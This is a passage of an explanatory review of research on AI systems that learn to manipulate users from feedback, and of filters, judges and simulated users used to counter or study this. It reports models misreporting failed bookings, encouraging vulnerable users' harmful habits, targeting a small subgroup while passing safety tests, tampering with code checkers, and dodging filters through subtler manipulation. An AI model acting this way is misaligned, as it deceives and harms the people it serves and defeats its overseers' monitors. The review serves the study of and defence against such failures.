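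Task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, which Abdulhai and colleagues do not consider a significant sacrifice. Some of the lost reward may have come from misleading buyers about a house that lacked three of the five features. Supervised training on filtered data roughly halved misalignment with almost no loss of reward, so it is an option for a designer who can't accept the full drop. Asking for honesty was unreliable. A much larger Llama told to be truthful had a misalignment of 0.75, the worst in the comparison.

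The evidence has the same weakness as the recommender results, because the researchers evaluated the trained models with the same measure they had used in training. The listener was a language model, and they reported no new human ratings of the trained sellers. A seller may therefore have learned to score well with the model that estimates beliefs without being equally honest with people.

True statements can mislead even when the estimate of beliefs is perfect. For example, a buyer who hears that a house has many bathrooms may assume it also has many bedrooms. Abdulhai and colleagues left such links between features out of their task because these links would have made deception harder for people to judge.

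Belief misalignment also doesn't measure changes in what the buyer wants. A seller who truthfully praised the garage until the buyer came to care about garages would receive no penalty.

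## Can manipulation be filtered out or punished instead?

The five interventions change what a system gains by influencing people. A simpler approach leaves the score alone and has a person or another model flag training examples that look manipulative, which the designer then removes or penalizes. The training against false beliefs used this approach for one kind of manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried it on language models that had learned a wider range of manipulative behaviour from simulated users.

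### Learning from thumbs up

They built four kinds of conversation:

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user describes a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | A booking fails, but the user can't see the error message | Claim that it succeeded, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
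| Politics | The user's question reveals their political views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Each round of further training worked as follows:

1. The model talks to simulated users, for one exchange in the therapy and politics settings and two in the others.
2. A second language model predicts how each user would rate the replies, from 1 to 10.
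3. The researchers treat the top sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs down.
4. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), an algorithm that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of paired comparisons, makes replies of the first kind more likely and replies of the second kind less likely.

The rounds continued until the ratings levelled off. To measure harm, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini score each conversation for the worst behaviour in that setting, such as lying about a booking. They then calculated the share of conversations that scored above the midpoint of the scale. In the advice setting, they counted how many simulated users took the harmful action.

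Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. It also appeared in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. But the settings made this behaviour easy to learn. The booking tool always failed, and the assistant's instructions included a note that users wouldn't know about an error unless it told them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how often it does.

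Several of the earlier remedies would do little in the therapy setting. These users already want approval, so scoring by their current preferences would still favour encouragement. A one-step horizon wouldn't help either, because the reward comes in the same exchange. A judge with its own standard of harm might catch cases that those remedies miss.

### Singling out 2 per cent of users

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then created a population of therapy users in which only some did. These vulnerable users had profiles that suggested the chatbot could easily sway them, and they rated encouragement highly. The other users seemed independent and preferred to be told to stop.

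Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This policy gets the highest ratings because it gives each group what it likes.

The model learned to target vulnerable users even when nothing described them as gullible. In one variation, half the users were vulnerable and the only clue was their favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the red group faster than it learned to target vulnerable users when the profiles mentioned gullibility. In another variation, the opening messages were identical, so the model had to tell users apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with others.

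Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to detect. The model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

### More safety training

The first mitigation mixed safety data from two public collections of good and bad replies into every training round. It had little effect on harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the training examples. It improved scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer while still encouraging its users' harmful habits. A model can learn to answer ordinary prompts safely and give harmful replies only to users who reward them.

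### Judges that veto training examples

The second mitigation was a filter. GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and vetoed harmful ones before the model could learn from them. Williams and colleagues tried four versions:

- The judge answers a general question about whether the replies were harmful.
- The judge checks the replies against a long list of principles.
- The judge rates harm from 1 to 5, and the filter removes anything above 2.
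- The filter uses vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them.

Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every setting. Using the five-point scale together with thumbs-down examples didn't combine their benefits.

In the booking setting, filtering backfired. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip. This is probably harder to detect, because a traveller will eventually discover that a ticket doesn't exist but may never realize that a chatbot talked them out of booking for no good reason. The researchers had expected the filter to work here because they let the judge see the error messages and told it that hiding an error was deception.

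Filtering with a judge gave poor results for two reasons. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed subtle manipulation, so harmful examples stayed in the training data. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Williams and colleagues don't report a separate usefulness score for the filtered models. The booking setting offered little usefulness to measure, since no booking could succeed and the best reply was to admit the error. In most settings, the judge vetoed a large share of conversations, which would be expensive for a developer who had to collect them from real users.

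*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot partly on scores from a model that predicts which replies users will mark with a heart. The predictor sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Filtering the predictor's training data with a safety classifier helped only marginally, so the researchers left the data largely unfiltered and rewarded safety and helpfulness separately.

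These extra rewards did not fully offset the pressure to earn hearts. At the lower of two weights on the heart predictor, heart reactions rose by 9.7 per cent and the helpfulness score fell by 4 per cent. At the higher weight, hearts rose by 28 per cent and helpfulness fell by 16 per cent. The chatbot also started saying goodbye needlessly, because farewells tend to attract hearts. The filter targeted a bias against refusals, not manipulation, so its failure is only indirect evidence about filters for manipulation.

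### How good are the judges?

GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and a newer judge might miss less. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on customer-service replies in which an assistant promoted one option. The judges had to decide whether each reply exploited something the customer had disclosed, such as money worries, or was ordinary sales talk. Half the replies were exploitative, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash were right about 62 per cent of the time. Small models trained for the task were right 79 per cent of the time from the reply alone, and 83 per cent when they also read the customer's message.

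The trained detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability that weren't in their training data. They also missed more exploitation when the customer was vulnerable, perhaps because comforting and exploitative replies both mention the customer's troubles. These assistants were following a business's hidden instructions and had not learned manipulation from feedback, so the experiment measures how well judges recognize manipulation. It doesn't show what happens when a model trains against those judges.

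The wording of the question may matter as much as the choice of judge. To label the data, Jiang and colleagues had two older language models check whether each sentence used the customer's situation as leverage. Where the two models agreed with each other and two human annotators did too, the models' labels matched the humans' 96 per cent of the time. This figure leaves out the hardest cases, but it suggests that a filter should check each sentence for a specific behaviour instead of judging whether the whole reply is harmful.

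When manipulation is rarer, a larger share of the conversations a filter flags are harmless. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations are manipulative, and a judge classifies 80 per cent of each kind correctly. It catches 16 of the 20 but also flags 196 harmless conversations, so more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong. The four it misses make up 0.5 per cent of the conversations left after filtering. But manipulative replies tend to earn high ratings, so they would make up a larger share of the thumbs-up examples that remain.

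Even a small amount of cheating left in the training data can matter. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models learned to solve arithmetic puzzles from worked examples and could cheat by tampering with the program that checked their answers. They picked up cheating when as few as 1 per cent of the examples contained it.

A filter that judges every outcome correctly may still not be enough. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal and colleagues generated answers with one prompt and trained a model on them with another. The model became more likely to cheat on tests, even though every outcome in the training data was labelled correctly. About half of the written reasoning behind those answers mentioned the test, and 32 per cent stated an intention to pass it. A filter that checks only the final answer would leave such reasoning in. The procedure was unusual, so the result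 shows only that the effect is possible.

### Removing an example or penalizing it

Suppose a manipulative reply earns *g* points more than an honest one when the judge misses it, and the judge catches a share *q* of such replies. If the filter discards the replies it catches, they teach the model nothing, and the average push towards manipulation is

(1 − *q*)*g*.

This is positive unless the judge catches everything, so an imperfect filter slows the learning of manipulation without reversing it. If a caught reply instead scores *p* points less than an honest one, the average push is

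(1 − *q*)*g* − *qp*,

which is negative when *q* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *p*). With *g* = 1 and *p* = 4, the judge has to catch only a little over 20 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the judge is equally likely to catch every kind of manipulation. If it always misses one kind, then *q* is zero for that kind and the push is *g*, however large the penalty. Of the booking assistant's two strategies, for example, the judge caught false claims of success but often missed attempts to put the user off.

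*Steering RL Training* (2025) compared penalties with filtering on a coding task where a small model, Qwen3-4B, could cheat by replacing the function that tested its code. Without intervention, it cheated 79 per cent of the time. When a monitor identified cheating perfectly, the interventions stopped it, and the model coded at least as well as one trained where cheating was impossible. Less accurate monitors still reduced cheating, but lower accuracy was associated with worse coding. Some of these monitors were perfect ones to which the researchers had added errors. If those errors were random, the model had no consistent blind spot to exploit, so the interventions faced an easier test than they would with a judge that has blind spots.

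In REALab, Uesato and colleagues first tested a learned tampering detector on a separately trained agent that tampered, and it flagged 98 per cent of episodes. They then used the detector as a penalty during training. Where rewards were secure, it cut tampering from 6 to 2 per cent of episodes, but where they were not, tampering occurred in 84 per cent of episodes with the detector and 78 per cent without it. A detector's accuracy on existing behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform once a system trains against it.

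### Recognizing manipulation or removing its reward

A filter or penalty has to recognize every form of manipulation the system might find, because the original score still rewards any that the filter or penalty misses. Changing the objective avoids this requirement, but decoupled approval assumes that tampering raises all ratings equally, and a path-specific objective needs an estimate of what users' preferences would otherwise have been.

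Filters and penalties work better than changing incentives when the agent already has no incentive to manipulate. The REALab agent with secure rewards tampered only by accident, so changing its incentives further couldn't have prevented the tampering. The penalty prevented about two thirds of these accidents and lowered the return only from 14.8 to 14.4. A similar penalty might discourage a recommender from narrowing its users' interests as a side effect, if a judge could recognize when this was happening.

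A judge also needs a standard for what counts as manipulation. It is easy to agree on one for a chatbot that encourages gambling, but not for Diana's AI trainer. A designer who changes the objective instead has the same problem, because they still have to choose which preferences to protect or which baseline to use.

Uesato and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, so that a penalty discourages the tampering the detector recognizes and the system gains nothing from the tampering it misses. They also suggest using a detector only to decide whether to release a finished system. Training then doesn't push the system to get past the detector, so the detector's measured accuracy should be more reliable. But if developers keep retraining until a system passes, they select for systems the detector doesn't flag, whether or not those systems manipulate people.

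## Do results from simulated users tell us about real people?

Most of the evidence on these interventions comes from simulated users. In the recommender experiments, researchers wrote the rule for how users change, and in most of the chat experiments, a language model played the user. Either kind of simulated user can behave differently from real people, and the choice of rule can reverse a result.

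### The same recommendations under two rules

On the simulated news site, seeing an article always makes a reader more interested in its topic. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) studies a different rule, biased assimilation, in which people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike.

It is easy to write both rules in the same notation. Let *p* be a user's preferences and *q* an item, each a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1. The user's rating of the item is *p*·*q*, which runs from −1 (strong dislike) to 1 (strong liking). After the user sees the item, the new preferences are one of the following, rescaled so that their squares again add up to 1:

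- *p* + η*q*, if exposure always attracts
- *p* + η(*p*·*q*)*q*, under biased assimilation

The number η sets how far one item moves the user. The first formula is the news site's rule, with η = 0.003. The second is the same except that it multiplies the step by the user's rating, so a negative rating moves the user in the opposite direction.

Suppose a platform shows the same item again and again to two users, one who starts out rating it −0.5 and one who starts at 0.5. With η = 0.1, their ratings develop as follows:

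| Times shown | Starts at −0.5, exposure attracts | Starts at −0.5, biased assimilation | Starts at 0.5, exposure attracts | Starts at 0.5, biased assimilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.42 | −0.83 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.89 | −0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The choice of rule hardly matters for a user who already likes the item, but a user who dislikes it comes to like it under one rule and hate it under the other. Dean and Morgenstern prove that under biased assimilation, repeating one item never changes the sign of the rating, no matter how many times the platform shows it.

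A system that learned to manipulate would therefore learn a different strategy depending on how users respond to exposure. If users drift toward whatever they are shown, the system could move any user to any target by showing it repeatedly, and the unpopular early recommendations would be a visible warning sign. Under biased assimilation, the system would have to move the user in stages. It could first repeat an item halfway between the user's tastes and the target, which this user would rate at 0.5, and then move closer to the target once the user's tastes had shifted. The user would like every item at the time it was shown, so a filter for unwelcome content would not flag any of them.

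The platform's incentive also differs under biased assimilation. Dean and Morgenstern show that the platform can get close to the maximum rating by repeating any item the user mildly likes, so it barely needs to plan. They think keeping preferences where they started is the more interesting problem. If the platform knows the user's initial preferences and has a rich enough range of content, it can choose a mix of items whose effects on those preferences roughly cancel. The total shortfall from perfect stability then grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

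Dean and Morgenstern cite earlier work showing that if everyone sees the same randomly chosen items under this rule, the population eventually splits into two opposed camps, so random content is not a neutral baseline here. They also mention evidence that people get bored with very similar recommendations, which would push in the opposite direction from both rules.

### Users who notice that they are changing

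All of these simulated users are passive. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who watch their own opinions and cut back when they have drifted too far. An opinion *x* lies between −1 and 1, and the platform keeps recommending content at position *u*. If the user clicks, the next opinion is

α*x*₀ + β*x* + (1 − α − β)*u*,

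where *x*₀ is the opinion the user started with. If the user doesn't click, the recommendation drops out and the opinion moves back towards *x*₀.

Suppose a user's opinion starts at −1 on a platform that always recommends content at +1, with α = 0.3 and β = 0.2. If the user clicks every time, the opinion moves from −1 to 0, then to 0.2, and settles at 0.25. If the user gradually stops clicking, it returns to −1. In a third version, the user clicks for part of each block of time and shortens that part whenever the opinion at the end of a block is too far from where it began. Opinions at the ends of blocks eventually stay within the user's tolerance, but they can move further in between because a single click moves this user's opinion halfway across the scale.

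In a follow-up, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), Mollabagher and Naghizadeh make clicking random and let friends influence one another. A user's probability of clicking falls to zero if the recommendations and the friends' opinions both stay far enough from the user's initial opinion. The platform can still influence this user through friends who keep clicking.

A platform that shifted these users' opinions too far would lose their clicks, so preventing the shift might not reduce clicks and might even increase them. But a system with a long horizon could learn to keep each user's drift just below the level that the user notices. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite surveys in which people report being strategic about what they click on, but this doesn't show how accurately people can detect shifts in their own opinions. The model assumes that they can detect them.

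### Language models in the part of the user

When a language model plays the user, nobody has to write a rule for how the user's preferences change, because the model generates the user's reactions. Several studies in 2026 compared those reactions with those of real people.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulators, using the same customer-service agent throughout. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour and ratings matched people's. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

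The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its turns, compared with 15 per cent for people. Simulators also gave more information at once and complained less. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people, but up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. Telling one simulator about these differences, to try to fix it, lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6.

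In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied open conversation, which is closer than these practical errands to the settings where manipulation is a worry. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots and rank them, then had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's own description of their values and preferences.

Overall, the simulated users ranked the four chatbots in the same order as people did, but they were poor substitutes for individuals. They picked the same favourite as their human counterpart 32 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 per cent of the time. The simulated users also chose whichever chatbot was presented first in 45 per cent of trials and whichever was presented last in 7 per cent, a bias that people hardly showed.

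For research on manipulation, the more serious difference was in how the conversations developed. When a real user became more flattering and agreeable, the chatbot did too in its next turn, and vice versa. With simulated users, the chatbot became less flattering and agreeable instead. An experiment on simulated users could therefore miss this kind of spiral entirely. Kirk and colleagues note that they tested a common but fairly basic way of simulating people, and that better methods exist.

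Newer simulators differ from real users in other ways. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) had simulators write the user's next message in 1,777 real conversations where an assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5 per cent of challenges and 8.2 per cent of endorsements. A simulator based on a GPT-6 model pushed back 27.1 per cent of the time in both cases.

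This simulator mostly checked facts. When the assistant endorsed a belief that the simulated user was supposed to hold but a separate model judged wrong, the simulator objected 58 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for real users. This simulator would therefore reward flattery based on false claims less than people would, and training a chatbot with it could make the chatbot look safer than it is. Two Claude simulators responded to challenges and endorsements much as people do, but pushed back far too often overall. Language models did all the labelling, so the exact percentages are less certain than the difference between simulated and real users.

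### Realistic answers and accurate effects

To evaluate a remedy, a simulator has to predict how much people's behaviour changes when a designer applies it. A simulator can be bad at this even if it imitates people's answers well.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) compares how well language models predict individual answers with how well they predict the average effect of an intervention. It uses a real experiment on 11 ways of influencing attitudes to climate change, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three language models predicted each participant's answers from a personal profile. Their predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, about the same as the 23 to 24 points for simple regressions fitted to the human data. Their estimates of an intervention's average effect were off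 by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions.

Making the simulated answers more realistic didn't help. Li and Ji chose the prompt whose simulated answers best matched those of people who had received no intervention, since researchers would normally have only that information. The chosen prompt made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. The three models were small or old by late 2026, so the sizes of these errors may not hold for newer ones, but choosing a simulator by the wrong criterion is a problem with any model.

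*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a simulator can go wrong even if it writes perfectly lifelike text. Developers often label past conversations by how they ended, such as "bought something", and train a simulator to act out a given label. Suppose one item sells 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and the old recommender offered each equally often, so half of the recorded conversations end in a sale. A new recommender that always offers the better item would really succeed 80 per cent of the time, but the simulator would still give it a 50 per cent success rate because it draws its endings from the old records. By the same reasoning, it would give 50 per cent to a recommender that always offered the worse item. Such a simulator could therefore show two remedies as tied when one is four times as good.

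Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend conditioning the simulator only on traits fixed before the conversation, such as patience, or on a state that it updates turn by turn. Problems like this are hard to detect. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, and three existing sets of quality measures each detected only five or six. All three missed a simulated user who favoured one agent over the others. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own set of measures detected all ten faults.

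### What recommendations and conversations do to people

Experiments with real users have mostly found small effects on political attitudes. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. Liu, Hu, Savas and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, gave nearly 9,000 people balanced or slanted video recommendations on a site resembling YouTube and also found little effect on their policy views.

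The effect isn't always negligible. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) changed how much hostile political content people saw on X for ten days. Participants' feelings towards the other party moved by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

None of these experiments tested a recommender that had learned over a long horizon to change its users. They also measured political attitudes, whereas most of the simulations concern tastes in content. The experimental results make it less likely that ordinary feeds transform people's politics within weeks, but they provide little evidence about what a more capable optimizer could do in years.

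Conversation can have larger effects. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), chatbots instructed to persuade moved opposing voters by almost 4 points on a 100-point scale in the United States and up to 10 in Canada and Poland. A month later, about a third of the effect remained among Americans and about half among Britons. Tadepalli reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the best models that year moved people about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Tadepalli argues that nothing comparable has appeared outside such studies.

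One reason may be that participants in these studies have agreed to sit through an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

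This is the most direct evidence that influence built into everyday use can be weak. But the researchers told the chatbot what to argue and to whom, whereas a system that learned manipulation from feedback would look for the subjects and people where influence is rewarded. A small average effect can also come from a large effect on a few people. If a system moved 2 per cent of its users by 50 points and left everyone else alone, the average would be 1 point. The models in the simulated therapy sessions learned to target a vulnerable 2 per cent of users.

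Counting manipulative replies doesn't measure how much harm they do. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* describes an experiment with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to, and in 8.8 per cent when it only had a hidden goal. How often it used them did not reliably predict how much people's beliefs or spending changed, and results in India differed from those in the other two countries. Many tests of remedies count manipulative replies, but a remedy that halves that count may reduce the effect on people by much more or much less than half.

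### The GPT-4o update

The closest real counterpart to the simulated thumbs-up experiments is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

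OpenAI released the model after automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the users' response.

Williams and colleagues had published their simulated version of this problem the year before, so here a simulation correctly predicted a kind of failure, though it could not have predicted how strong the effect would be. OpenAI's update also changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from ratings. In a cleaner test, Kirk and colleagues trained a small Llama model on ratings that people had given in 2023, and its sycophancy rose by half a point on a ten-point scale. In 2025 the same people, who did not know which model was which, preferred the models trained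 this way.

Both cases show models changing to suit people, but it is much less clear whether the people changed. After two years, 92 per cent of Kirk and colleagues' participants still agreed with what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, although most had come to use chatbots more.

### What carries over from a simulation

*Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two uses of a simulator. The first is a basic check of whether a learning method can find and exploit a pattern in the simulator. The second is to forecast how a system will perform once deployed, which requires evidence that the simulator is accurate enough.

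Most findings from the experiments on manipulation are of the first kind. A proof applies to any people who meet its assumptions. For instance, decoupled approval cancels any influence that raises all of a person's ratings equally, and human data are needed only to measure how much real influence does this. Failures also carry over in a limited sense. If an ordinary algorithm learns to polarize simulated users, nothing in the algorithm prevents it from polarizing real users who react the same way. A remedy that fails in a simple simulation, as context swapping did on the news site, at least does not work in every setting.

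The effect sizes and losses measured in simulation are forecasts of what would happen with real people. For example, the penalty on preference shifts reduced engagement in a simulator whose designers had made some users worth much more than others. If that gap had been smaller, manipulation would have gained less, and preventing it would probably have reduced engagement less.

The ranking of remedies is also a prediction about which would work best for real people. A one-step horizon would protect users from deliberate polarization, but not from having their interests narrowed by content they already enjoy. The best remedy depends on which of these happens more to real people, and no simulator can show that.

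As a compromise, Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing many agents in simulation, then repeating a smaller, varied set of tasks with people to see whether the agents rank in the same order. For manipulation, the tests with people would have to last long enough for preferences to change and measure those changes separately from how much people liked the agent.
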